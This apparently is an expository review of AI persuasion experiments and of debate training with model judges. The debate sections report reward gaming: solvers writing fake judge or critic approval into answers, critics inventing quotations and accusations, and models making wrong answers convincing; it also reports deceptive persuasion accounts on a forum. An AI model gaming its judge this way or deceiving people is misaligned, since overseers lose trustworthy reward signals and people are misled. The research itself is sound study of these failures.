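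Compared with a conversation about something else, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. The AI was about three times as effective, but that ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' true effect could be from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The AI persuaded slightly more people to give something, and its donors gave noticeably more.

Linch (2026) objects in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* that decisions about fractions of a pound may be weak evidence about real donations. The objection is reasonable, because the persuadees had only just received the money, and giving away a windfall is easier than setting up a monthly payment from a bank account. Canvassers may also have skills that matter only when the sum is large enough for people to hesitate.

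The AI outperformed canvassers at both changing opinions and raising donations, but the researchers changed its instructions between the two. They told it to change opinions by supplying information about the issue, and to raise donations by explaining concretely what an individual gift achieves. They did this because, in an earlier study, the best way to change opinions was not the best way to get people to act.

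That study, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), consisted of two experiments with 14,779 British adults, some of whom took part in both. A computer assigned each participant to one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as voting reform, the welfare of pigs and the right of asylum seekers to work. Most then talked for about seven minutes with a model instructed to get them to sign. The control group talked about a neutral subject, such as recycling. Signing meant entering a name and email address on a separate page and agreeing to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition.

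The conversations raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and by 19.7 in the second. They also changed people's opinions of the petitions, though only by 0.15 standard deviations in the second experiment. But the versions that changed opinions most weren't the ones that collected the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and instruction in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second.

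These correlations are too imprecise to rule out a moderate relationship. With 15 conditions, a correlation of 0.05 has a 95% interval from about −0.5 to 0.5, and with eight conditions the interval is even wider. All eight strategies also worked about equally well at getting signatures, which would make a relationship harder to detect.

The comparison between instructions is more convincing. In the first experiment, the instruction to give information about the issue changed opinions by 0.20 standard deviations, while randomly chosen persuasion instructions changed them by 0.07. The two were about equally good at getting people to sign. In the second experiment, issue information was among the best strategies for changing opinions and the worst for getting signatures, raising signing by 16.2 points. Having people plan when and how they would act raised it by 21.2 points, and letting the model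 combine all the strategies raised it by 23.7. How much people said they had learned predicted changes in opinion very well (correlations of 0.87 and 0.85) but did not predict signing.

Opinions changed mainly among people who didn't already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who did. Campaigners similarly distinguish persuading opponents from mobilising supporters. Someone who already thinks Parliament needs a fairer voting system doesn't need more evidence, and may only need somebody to show them the form.

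Even a model that is good at both changing opinions and getting people to act could therefore improve at one without improving at the other. Training a model to supply more facts about an issue would probably make it better at changing opinions but do little to help it get people to sign petitions. Debate training, which rewards winning a verdict, seems much closer to changing opinions than to getting people to act. But a verdict is also a decision, and the mock posts in the conspiracy experiments showed that people can treat a public act differently from a private belief.

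### What remains after several months

In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues had 2,782 persuadees from the first three experiments rate the policy positions again. The AI's effect on them had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

The AI's lead had shrunk to 1.5 points but not disappeared. That makes it less likely that people had simply told the researchers what they wanted to hear, since few would still feel obliged to do so most of a year later. The AI's effect also didn't fade faster than the human one. One might have expected it to, because the AI's long, fast messages left little time to think, and people who change their minds without thinking hard about the arguments tend to change them back sooner.

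Most of the fading probably happens early. In the 2025 experiments, about 40% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. If the effect kept shrinking by 60% each month, almost none would be left after ten months, but about 14% remained. The experiments used different models and issues, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a small part of the change in opinion is fairly stable.

In the donation experiment, by contrast, neither the AI's nor the canvassers' earlier conversation had a detectable effect on how much people gave when they received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later. That may not matter to a fundraiser who collects the money on the day, but a campaign that needs votes in November would have to talk with people shortly before the election, or repeatedly. These experiments didn't test whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

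### Eight weeks of ordinary use

In all of these experiments, the researchers paid people to have the conversation. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes, assigning 3,160 participants to three groups. The first group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third did too, and then had a single conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to persuade them.

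Eight weeks of secret persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved them by 0.36, more than ten times as much. When people had to say whether they were for or against the policy, the effects were 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. If the groups were equal in size, the margin of error would be between 0.06 and 0.09 standard deviations. The secret persuasion may therefore have had no effect, or two or three times the estimated effect, but either would be much weaker than the effect of the open conversation.

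The skill shown in persuasion experiments may not carry over to everyday life. To persuade someone it is helping with a spreadsheet or a recipe, a chatbot has to find a good moment to raise the subject, make its point briefly and avoid sounding like a campaigner, and being able to produce 37 claims on request may not help it do any of these.

The other possibility is that people hardly ever met the argument. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) separates two steps in persuasion, receiving a message and accepting it. If a share $p$ of people receive the argument and it moves those people by $e$ on average, the average over everyone is

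$$\text{average shift}=p\times e.$$

On its own, the average of 0.034 fits two explanations equally well. The hidden argument may have been as persuasive as the open conversation for those who encountered it ($e=0.36$), in which case about 9% of people did (0.034/0.36). Or everyone may have encountered it and been moved by only 0.034 on average.

Other evidence suggests that limited exposure is at least part of the explanation. The open conversation persuaded participants from the same pool who had also spent weeks with a chatbot, so the small effect wasn't due to unusually stubborn people or to a policy on which nobody would change their minds. Secrecy itself doesn't seem to be the obstacle either. In the petition experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues told every persuading model to conceal its aim, and the models still got many more people to sign. However, those conversations were about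 the petition throughout.

Timing alone would also make the secret persuasion look weaker. People's opinions lose much of their initial change within a month. An aside in the second week left plenty of time for its effect to fade before the experiment ended, while the open conversation came at the end.

Exposure probably doesn't explain the whole difference, though, because even people who saw the argument would have seen it only in short asides. An experiment could separate the two explanations by randomly varying how often the chatbot raises the subject. If the effect grew in proportion, exposure would be the main limit. If it stayed near zero even when the subject came up every day, the chatbot would be bad at this kind of persuasion.

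Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracy, because chatbots can't force people into an openly persuasive conversation. That follows on either account, since even a strong persuasive skill has little effect on an election if few people encounter it.

### Persuasion outside experiments

Observers of the 2026 American midterms have had a similar argument. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, points out that every campaign and intelligence agency has access to AI, yet there is still no sign of it changing minds on a large scale. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans accounted for about 90% of that spending and did badly. Polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races.

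This is weak evidence about persuasive skill. An advertisement is a single message, even if a model wrote it, and the experiments found the largest effects in conversations. We also don't know how the Republicans would have done without the advertisements. A national swing has many causes, so a modest effect in either direction could go unnoticed.

Text messages are a closer match. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes campaign chatbots that can hold thousands of conversations a day using material the campaigns have approved. Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate in West Virginia who described himself as fairly opposed to AI, used one. According to Tadepalli, one campaign reported that only 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied to its chatbot, and 10% to 20% of those stayed in touch with it for an hour or more.

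Suppose every one of those replies led to a conversation as effective as the open one in Kalla's experiment, which moved 21% of people to the other side of the question. The campaign would then have shifted 0.017 × 21%, or about 0.4%, of the voters it texted, which no poll would detect. The chatbot could therefore appear ineffective even if it was as persuasive as in the experiments.

David Rand, who worked on the election and conspiracy experiments, makes the same point in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026), that a chatbot can persuade only people who first engage with it. Simon also considers getting attention the harder problem, but cites an estimate that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a chatbot, including the cost of reaching people, and $100 with traditional campaigning. If that estimate is right, low exposure makes AI persuasion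 hard to expand, but not a bad use of money.

Linch gives more weight to the missing effects. Despite the experiments, Linch's best guess is that AI falls between the median person and the median professional at persuasion. But Linch defines persuasion very broadly, to include building relationships, attracting attention and spreading ideologies. Much of the disagreement is about whether to use this definition or the narrower one from the experiments. Failing to get a reply is a failure of persuasion under Linch's definition, but under the narrower one it only means that no persuasion took place.

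One case outside a paid study did show large effects. Researchers in Zurich secretly ran GPT-4o accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people post their opinions and invite others to challenge them. Linch reports that the accounts changed minds more successfully than about 98% of the forum's users. In an earlier test by OpenAI, paid raters had put the same model's arguments at around the 78th percentile. The two figures measure different things, and the Zurich accounts lied about who they were. One posed as a rape victim, which may have made its arguments more moving. Still, the skill seems to have carried over to this forum, where people had asked for arguments.

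A human judge in a debate, much like a paid participant, has agreed to read both sides before deciding, so the debater hardly needs to win the judge's attention. Studies of paid participants who read every message are therefore a better guide to how a trained debater would affect the judge than studies of voters who ignore a text.

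## What does training to win debates before a model judge reward?

Debate training rewards whatever raises the judge's confidence, which could be better evidence, clearer writing or a trick that works on that judge. The model isn't told which answer is correct. It writes several speeches, another model judges the resulting debates, and a program turns the judge's confidence into a reward for each speech. An update then makes the better-rewarded speeches slightly more likely. These steps repeat over thousands of verdicts, whereas a participant in a persuasion experiment reports an opinion only once or twice.

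### One round of training, step by step

Arnesen and colleagues used models that are small by today's standards. Their questions came from QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about short stories, and the wrong answer in each debate was the one annotators had found most tempting. The judge's only evidence from the story was what the debaters quoted. In a debate about why a family was travelling through space, one side quoted a character's plans for a large community as evidence that the family were missionaries. The other side quoted the grandfather's boast of having made a hundred million dollars as evidence that they were after money.

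The judge was GPT-4 Turbo. As released, it sided with consultants 72% of the time, although they defended the right answer only half of the time. The researchers therefore trained it further on 1,611 transcripts of debates and consultancies, using human judges' verdicts as labels. Its stated confidence was also badly calibrated, so they used the probability it assigned to each debater's name instead. The reward was therefore a prediction of a human judge's verdict. But the researchers never retrained the judge on speeches by the debaters they were training, so nothing kept its predictions accurate as those debaters changed.

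The debaters were copies of Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta. They first learned the format by imitating 2,574 speeches by people and by GPT-4 Turbo. To find out which of the debaters' own speeches the judge preferred, Arnesen and colleagues had one of the two debaters write two versions of its opening speech. The debate continued from each version, and the same debater wrote two versions of its closing speech each time. This produced four complete debates, and the judge gave its confidence in that debater's side at the end of each. The reward for a closing speech was the judge's confidence at the end of that debate. The reward for an opening speech was the average confidence over the two debates that contained it.

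Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the debates starting with opening A end with confidences of 0.8 and 0.6, and those starting with opening B end with 0.6 and 0.4. The reward $r_0$ for A is then 0.7, and the reward $r_1$ for B is 0.5. The program converts these rewards into a target, which is the probability with which the trained model should prefer A to B:

$$P(A\succ B)=\sigma\big(\gamma(r_0-r_1)\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

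The constant $\gamma$ sets how much a difference in confidence counts. With the value for debate, $\gamma=7$, the target is $\sigma(7\times0.2)=\sigma(1.4)\approx0.80$.

The update itself is a variant of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method for training a model on pairs of better and worse outputs. It infers the model's current preference from how much likelier each speech has become during training:

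$$P_\theta(A\succ B)=\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(B)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\right]\right).$$

Here $\pi_\theta(A)$ is the probability that the model writes speech A, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)$ is the probability before this training, and $\beta$ is 0.5. Training pushes $P_\theta$ towards 0.80, which it reaches when the expression in square brackets equals 1.4/0.5 = 2.8. The ratio of A's probability to B's is then $e^{2.8}\approx16$ times what it was before training. In a speech of a few hundred words, a slight change in the probability of each word is enough to produce this increase.

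Ordinary DPO would set the target to 1 whenever the judge preferred A at all, so a preference of 0.51 to 0.50 would count as much as one of 0.9 to 0.1. With $\gamma=7$, the graded targets in those two cases are 0.52 and 0.996. In a preliminary comparison, debaters trained on graded targets beat debaters trained with ordinary DPO.

The formula uses only the difference between the two confidences. Raising the judge's confidence from 0.1 to 0.2 counts as much as raising it from 0.7 to 0.8, and the formula does not take into account whether the debater was defending the right answer. In each iteration, 1,252 questions supplied three pairs of speeches for each side, or 7,512 pairs, so half of the pairs trained the model to make a wrong answer more convincing. If debates still become more informative, it must be because the judge is easier to move towards the truth than away from it, as Irving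 and colleagues hoped.

### What an opponent changes

After training, the model won 82.5% of its debates against the version that had only imitated speeches. When two copies of the trained model debated each other, the judge chose the right answer 4 percentage points more often than when two copies of the earlier version debated. The gain is small but very unlikely to be due to chance. Training also raised how often the judge sided with consultants, from 36% to 50%, but the judge's accuracy with them didn't improve.

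After training, the debaters' speeches contained 96% more quoted words. This could easily explain the gain in accuracy, since quotations were what the judge lacked, and a story presumably contains more support for the right answer than for a wrong one. The consultants used 70% fewer quoted words after training, though the drop was barely significant. They also became repetitive, and by the end of training, 98% of the quoted material in their second speeches had already appeared in their first.

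Refuting false claims seems to have done little to help the judge in Arnesen and colleagues' experiments, although Irving and colleagues expected this to be the main way an opponent would help. The judge was 68% accurate when it read a single consultant, and 72% accurate when the researchers averaged its separate verdicts on consultants for the two answers. Accuracy was 75% when the judge read both consultants together, even though neither had seen the other's speeches, and 77% in debates. Most of the nine-point difference between a single consultant and a debate therefore comes from reading the case for both answers, and rebuttal can account for about two points at most.

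Another experiment isolated what a model learns from having an opponent. The researchers trained debaters and consultants to make only one speech each, with no replies. They then showed the judge two opposing speeches in the same format, written either by debaters or by consultants. The judge was equally accurate with both at the start of training. From halfway through training, the judge was more accurate with every version of the debaters than with any version of the consultants, though the difference from the final consultants wasn't significant.

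So the opponent changed what the model learned, even though the model never read the opponent's speech. This is probably because the judge read it. A judge may accept an unsupported assertion when it has nothing to compare it with, but the same assertion looks weak beside a speech full of quotations, so it loses reward for a debater but not for a consultant, who has no opponent.

Debaters also seemed to learn habits less tied to one judge than consultants did. Debaters' win rates with the training judge had a correlation of 0.98 with their win rates under a second judge, an ordinary GPT-4o, compared with 0.51 for consultants. Arnesen and colleagues suggest that the debaters learned generally useful ways of arguing, while the consultants learned the quirks of the judge they trained with.

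However, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o are both OpenAI GPT-4 models that probably learned from much of the same text and had similar training afterwards. Training on 1,611 transcripts is unlikely to have removed that similarity, so a debater that exploited a weakness common to both would win with both. The lower correlation for consultants may also partly reflect their narrower range of win rates, which rose only from 36% to 50% during training, while debaters' rose from 31% to 67%. When scores vary less, the same amount of noise lowers a correlation more.

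### Solving problems before a weaker judge

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind published an experiment with much more capable models and no assigned answers. A model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class writes a solution to a competition mathematics problem, and a critic then argues that the solution is wrong. The same model plays both roles with different instructions, and can reason in private before it writes. The judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, can solve about two thirds of the problems by itself. That is slightly better than the solver at the start of training, but the solver soon overtakes it.

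The judge votes eight times on each debate, and each player's reward is its share of the votes. If the solver gets six votes, it receives 0.75 and the critic receives 0.25. The two rewards always add up to 1, so one player can gain only if the other loses. To train the model on a debate, the program picks one turn at random, has the model write several versions of it, and compares the resulting rewards.

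Since the solver chooses its own answer, it can win by being right, which often seems to be the easiest way. Kenton and colleagues instructed some solvers to hide a mistake in their working and reach a wrong answer. Training gradually overrode the instruction, and the solvers went back to solving the problems correctly. The same thing happened without a critic, so a reasonably good judge evidently doesn't need one to reward correct answers.

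Training before a model judge can also reward exploiting the judge's weaknesses. Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising after its accuracy had peaked and begun to fall, which is the usual sign of judge hacking. The solver learned to insert comments that seemed to come from the judge or a critic, and these appeared in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training. The judge's own responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

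For example, in one problem a boss puts nine numbered letters on a secretary's pile during the day, and the secretary always types the top one. Letter 8 is done by lunchtime, and the solver must find how many typing orders are possible for the afternoon. The solver's answer was $2^7=128$, which assumes that each of the first seven letters might or might not still be waiting and that letter 9 would come next. But letter 9 might already be done or might arrive later in the afternoon, and the right answer is 704. The solution then included claims that the critic could find no flaws and that the judge would find the argument easy to follow, though this run had no critic. The judge repeated the solver's reasoning and accepted the answer.

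With a critic, the judge remained able to tell right answers from wrong ones for much longer, and accuracy levelled off instead of collapsing. Average peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model that received its reward directly from the correct answers. Debate therefore recovered

$$\frac{74.74-72.63}{77.30-72.63}=\frac{2.11}{4.67}\approx45\%$$

of the gap.

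That percentage is less precise than it looks. The 77.3% comes from a single training run, and if it were one point higher or lower, the share would be 37% or 57%. The levelling-off matters more in practice because debate is meant for tasks without an answer key, where a developer couldn't see accuracy falling and wouldn't know when to stop training. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate and used only half of each batch to train the solver, so some of the delay in judge hacking may reflect slower learning, but that wouldn't explain the higher peak.

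### How critics win

In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer responses and won almost every debate. The judge seems to have favoured length for its own sake. The solver's accuracy also collapsed in these runs, according to a post about the work by Kenton and colleagues. The researchers therefore gave critiques a limit of 50 to 150 words, and they now expect debate training to lead to judge hacking by default unless something restrains the players. The most persuasive conversations with people were also long and full of claims, so the limit may suppress a habit that would have helped outside debate.

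A critic can expose a wrong answer within 100 words. In one debate, the solver had to find the smallest possible value of an expression and chose the value at the edge of the range it had calculated. The critic replied that no permitted numbers reach that edge, because the equation they would have to satisfy has only one real solution there instead of three. The judge checked the claim, found it correct and rejected the answer. In another debate, the solution was right, but the critic claimed that the solver had contradicted itself over a special case. The judge worked through the algebra and dismissed the objection.

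Other critics complained about ambiguities in the problem, such as whether a number had to be real. These complaints occasionally won a vote or two but rarely a majority. Critics instructed to act as honest brokers and confirm correct solutions often did so early in training. Late in training they rarely conceded anything and behaved just like critics instructed to attack. A critic gets a reward only when the judge rejects the solution, so a critic that admits a solution is correct is likely to get nothing.

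When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting it to fewer than 50 words, the critics became bolder. They wrote in capitals, invented quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and these tactics easily swayed the judge. Letting the solver reply improved the judge's verdicts, but the solver also used capitals and accused the critic of misconduct. The verdicts improved even though both players were arguing worse, which suggests that the judge's accuracy is a poor guide to the quality of the arguments.

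A separate experiment shows that a critic that can recognize a correct solution still has to learn to persuade the judge, and that this is hard to train. Critics rewarded for telling correct solutions from incorrect ones learned to do so reasonably well, while those rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict improved only slowly. The judge may have been too inconsistent for the critics to learn from, or its verdicts too hard to change.

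Kenton and colleagues mostly don't mind if the critic lies. They plan to use only the solver's first answer when they deploy the model, and they compare the critic to a defence lawyer whose job is to argue the case regardless of guilt. That makes sense if the aim is to train a good solver. But the solver and the critic are the same model, and nobody has reported whether the critic's habits reappear when a user asks the model to criticise something or argue a case.

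Kenton and colleagues compare their experiment with a concurrent one that had a more troubling result. Its debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba, and they worked on easier mathematics problems with a smaller judge. The solver's accuracy rose, but the critic learned to condemn every solution harshly, and the judge increasingly rejected correct ones. When the critic had two turns, it called the solution correct in the first and denounced it in the second, when the solver could no longer reply.

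The solver probably kept improving because training compares its attempts at a problem with one another. Even if the judge rejects most attempts, it may reject correct ones slightly less often, and that difference is enough to train the solver. Kenton and colleagues point out that the model could solve most of the problems before training, and that the experimenters had to restrict its reasoning to leave room for improvement. The published results also come from a single run of each version.

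### Does the opponent have to learn?

Training both sides is expensive and unstable, so it would be convenient if an ordinary, untrained critic were enough. The research group Arcadia Alignment tested this in 2026 with best-of-N selection instead of training. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, and a weaker model judged every combination. Picking the solution that the judge rates highest out of ten imitates a solver that has learned to please the judge. Picking the most damaging critique imitates a critic that has learned to win. With full pressure on both sides, the judge's final confidence is

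$$\max_a\min_c J(a,c),$$

where $J(a,c)$ is its confidence in solution $a$ after reading critique $c$. This is the graded counterpart of the condition in the original proposal, that an argument should survive every possible reply.

On ten programming problems, selecting solutions without any critique raised the judge's approval but lowered the share that were correct. Adding an ordinary critique removed this effect, and choosing the most damaging critique made no detectable difference to accuracy. Longer solutions with more reasoning didn't remove the effect, so the benefit of critique didn't come merely from giving the models more words.

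The pattern varied by task. On visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI-1 benchmark, selection improved accuracy by about 20 points even without a critic, so selecting for a judge's approval doesn't always lead to hacking. On formal proofs in Lean, letting the solver reply to the critic reduced accuracy.

These results seem to conflict with preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, in which an untrained critic was no better than no critic. But selection can only choose among solutions the model would have written anyway, while training can teach a solver new habits that work against a particular critic on problem after problem. An untrained critic can't adapt to those habits, so a critic may need training only when the solver is trained for a long time. Arcadia Alignment also doesn't treat its null result as conclusive, because its main experiments covered only 28 problems, too few to detect small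 effects.

The value of an opponent also depends on what it adds. In the reading task, most of the benefit came from seeing the two sides together. But in mathematics, when Kenton and colleagues showed the judge two solutions to the same problem and rewarded the one it preferred, reward hacking set in faster than with one solution. The two speeches in the reading task defended different answers and contained different quotations, whereas two attempts by the same solver may contain the same mistake, leaving the judge to choose between them on style.

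### Do tricks that work on one judge work on others?

A trick that works only on the judge that rewarded it is weak evidence about persuading people. Some experiments without an opponent suggest that model judges share many weaknesses. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained Qwen3 models on school mathematics using their own verdicts as the reward, and limited their reasoning so that only about 20% of their answers were correct. The judge's approval rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at 20%.

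Judges from other developers also accepted more of the wrong answers after this training, although they had supplied none of the reward. The share rose from 48% to 57% for a Llama judge and from 76% to 92% for a Gemma judge. When a Qwen, a Llama and a Gemma judge all had to agree, they still accepted 55% of the wrong answers. Agreement between two GPT-4 models is therefore weak evidence that an argument is good, and even agreement between models from different companies isn't conclusive.

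There is a simple limit on how much a model can gain by fooling a judge. If a share $a$ of its answers is correct and the judge approves a share $p$, then

$$p-a\le1-a,$$

because only wrong answers can win undeserved approval. At 20.9% accuracy the limit was 79.1 points, and the model came close to it with a gap of 73.5. In a version of the task where the model started at 83.6% accuracy, the limit was 16.4 points and the gap was 8.6. The incentive to make mistakes convincing is thus greatest on problems that the model can't yet solve. This is a worry for debate, which its supporters want to use on very hard problems.

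Zhou found that the judge accepted far fewer wrong answers when it had to write down its own answer before assessing the one in front of it. It accepted 1.2% of them, compared with 72% when its instructions told it only to recompute the answer and reject anything doubtful. But this works only if the judge can solve the problem itself, and debate is intended for cases where it can't.

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) asked whether how quickly a model learns to fool its judge depends on how good the judge is or on how far ahead of the model it is. The experiment trained two small Qwen models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, in 12 combinations with various judges. Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training tended to accept fewer wrong ones afterwards (a correlation of −0.69). A larger lead didn't reliably protect them. The smaller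 model fooled a 3-billion-parameter judge 3.5 times sooner than the larger model fooled a 7-billion-parameter one, even though the 3-billion judge had the larger lead.

This suggests that improving the judge matters more than keeping the model it judges less capable than the judge, but 12 combinations were too few to separate the two explanations statistically. Only one judge was smaller than the model it judged, and that judge was about as good at the task as the model. The results therefore provide little evidence about a weak judge and a much stronger debater. They agree with those of Kenton and colleagues in one respect, that a weaker judge is easier to hack.

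Wang found less transfer between judges than Zhou did. Wrong answers that fooled the weakest Qwen judge rarely fooled a Llama judge, but some of those that fooled stronger Qwen judges also fooled it. Perhaps a weak judge rewards crude errors that other judges catch, while a strong judge misses only errors that are hard for anyone to see. A typical example, which a person in a hurry could also miss, is a tidy solution whose only mistake is in the last step, where 5 + 8 + 28 is given as 31 instead of 41.

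What pleases a judge on some questions also seems to please it on many others. In the experiments of Kenton and colleagues, gains in the judge's approval carried over from training problems to new ones better than gains from training on correct answers did. That makes sense if the judge has the same weaknesses on every problem, while a piece of mathematics helps with only a few. A skill can therefore work on many questions but only on one judge. Model judges may also be a poor guide to human judges. In the experiments of Carro and colleagues, debates raised the accuracy of human judges from 41.3% to 57.6% but brought no comparable gain for weaker model judges in most settings.

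### Which habits could work on people?

Some of the habits that debate training rewards could help with any audience, though not all of them are honest:

- Quoting evidence that the audience can't look up. A person who hasn't read the story needs the quotations as much as a model does.
- Reaching the right answer when free to choose one, since a correct solution gives a critic less to attack.
- Finding the one step on which the other side's case depends and explaining the mistake briefly.
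- Making errors hard to see, as in a fluent solution with a wrong sum at the end.
- Inventing quotations or accusations. This works on a judge that doesn't check them, and people in conversation often don't check either.

Others probably help only with the judge that rewarded them, or with models very much like it:

- Writing the judge's approval into the solution. A person would probably find it odd to read that they were already convinced.
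- Repeating the same quotations, as the consultants did. Their success with the training judge was a poor guide to their success with GPT-4o.
- Objecting to the wording of a problem in the hope of winning one or two votes out of eight. A single reader who finds the objection petty may simply ignore it.
- Praising a solution and then condemning it in the last turn, which pays only if the judge overlooks the reversal and the rules prevent a reply.

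## Do model judges and people respond to the same arguments?

Whether a habit learned in training with a model judge would work on people depends on how similarly model judges and people react to the same text. Direct comparisons seem to contradict each other, partly because the researchers asked their judges different questions. In one, the models' judgements matched people's only slightly more often than chance. In another, a model agreed with the majority of people more often than people agreed with one another.

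Someone who reads an argument can judge its *perceived strength*, meaning how good it looks beside another argument. They can also change or keep their own opinion and, if the question has a right answer, say which answer they now think is correct. These judgements can disagree, as when a juror finds the prosecutor more eloquent but still votes to acquit.

In *Can Language Models Recognize Convincing Arguments?*, Rescala, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues tested separately whether models could tell strong arguments from weak ones and whether they could judge which arguments would appeal to a particular person. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) make a related distinction about courts, where a judge has to decide the legal question and not which advocate argued better.

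Persuasion experiments measure how much people's opinions change, while the judge in debate training usually has to say which answer is correct. A model that can stand in for a human debate judge could therefore still respond to arguments differently from a voter.

### Opinion change

On r/ChangeMyView, the forum where the Zurich accounts argued, people who change their minds mark the reply that persuaded them with a delta symbol. Chen, Chen and Li (2026) used these marks to test eight models in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (They are a different team from Chen, Kalla and Le, who compared chatbots with a campaign advertisement.) The test used 3,016 pairs of replies to the same post, one that had earned a delta and one that hadn't. Each model played the original poster, read one reply at a time, and answered whether it had changed its mind.

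The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's $\kappa$ (kappa), which corrects for matches that would happen by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of matching judgements and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

Take MiniMax-M2.5, one of the eight models. In 21.7% of all its judgements, it rejected a reply that had changed the poster's mind, and in 21.8% it accepted one that hadn't. It therefore agreed with the posters 100 − 21.7 − 21.8 = 56.5% of the time. Half of the replies had succeeded, so a model that guessed would match 50% of the labels however often it said yes. This gives

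$$\kappa=\frac{0.565-0.5}{1-0.5}=0.13.$$

Across the eight models, $\kappa$ ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5. Even GPT-5.5 disagreed with the posters about 41% of the time.

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GLM-4.7 were about equally bad at distinguishing replies that had worked from those that hadn't, though Gemini accepted far more of both. It accepted 84% of the replies that had worked and 75% of those that hadn't, while GLM-4.7 accepted 38% and 27%.

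The wording of the task also made a large difference. When Chen and colleagues asked the models to predict the poster's reaction as outside observers, all eight became harder to persuade. Gemini's acceptance rate for the same replies fell from about 80% to about 20%. A developer's instructions to a judge therefore affect how easily it is persuaded.

These low values of $\kappa$ don't necessarily mean that models react differently from people in general. Each label records how one person reacted, and another person with the same opinion might have reacted differently. Some labels are also misleading, because a reply without a delta may have started an exchange that persuaded the poster later. Chen and colleagues didn't have other people judge the replies, so we don't know what $\kappa$ a typical person would have achieved.

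The models agreed with one another more than any of them agreed with the posters. Pairs of models had $\kappa$ values from 0.190 to 0.548, and even the lowest was slightly above the highest value between a model and the posters. The models may share preferences that people lack. But noise in the human labels could also explain the gap, because it lowers agreement between models and posters without affecting agreement between models.

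### Which features persuade each audience?

The features of successful replies are better evidence of a real difference between people and models, because noise in individual labels largely averages out over thousands of replies. Chen and colleagues estimated how nine features of the posts and replies related to success with each. In this selection of their results, an odds ratio above 1 means the feature was associated with more persuasion, and one below 1 means it was associated with less.

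| Feature | Odds ratio for people | Odds ratio for models |
|---|---|---|
| Longer reply | 1.46 | 1.36 |
| Links in the reply | 1.16 | 1.11 |
| Lists or bullet points in the reply | 1.06 | 1.05 |
| Words that don't appear in the original post | 1.15 | 0.91 |
| Confident words such as "certainly" | 1.07 | 1.01 |
| "We" and "our" in the reply | 1.03 | 0.90 |
| Longer original post | 0.95 | 0.83 |

Model judges and people both favoured long replies with links. Critics learned to write at length when they had no word limit, and this habit might therefore persuade people too.

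The clearest difference was that replies with new vocabulary did better with people, while replies that stayed close to the original post did better with models. Confident wording helped with people but had no clear effect on models. Replies that used "we" and "our" also seemed to do worse with models, perhaps because inclusive language makes an argument sound less forceful.

The odds ratios for lists and bullet points are almost identical for models and people, although Chen and colleagues describe the models as more responsive to formatting. Only the models' result was statistically significant, but the analysis of models pooled eight judgements of every reply, which makes small effects easier to detect.

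People also responded more to emotion. Replies that relied on emotional appeals alone persuaded posters 41.7% of the time and models only 24.3% of the time, though there were only about 60 such replies, so the size of the gap is uncertain. A much larger group of replies combined logic, emotion and an appeal to credibility, such as personal experience or an expert source. These persuaded posters 57.1% of the time and models 65.9% of the time. Chen and colleagues conclude that models give more weight to credibility than people do. If so, debate training could reward sounding like an expert more than a human audience would.

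Agreement between models and people was about the same whether the original post made a claim about facts, about values or about what someone should do. More agreement on factual claims would have been good news for debate training.

### Anthropic's attempt to replace the readers

Training a persuasive model cheaply requires an automatic way to score arguments. In its 2024 experiments on written arguments, Anthropic also tried using models in place of its human readers. It reported that the models' scores "did not correlate well" with human judgements, but gave no figure.

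Anthropic suggested three possible reasons. The models might favour arguments they wrote themselves, they might shift their ratings because they tend to agree with whatever they read, or they might not understand social situations well enough to judge what people find persuasive. The first two would be serious problems in a judge that supplies a training reward, since a debater could gain by imitating the judge's style or exploiting its tendency to agree.

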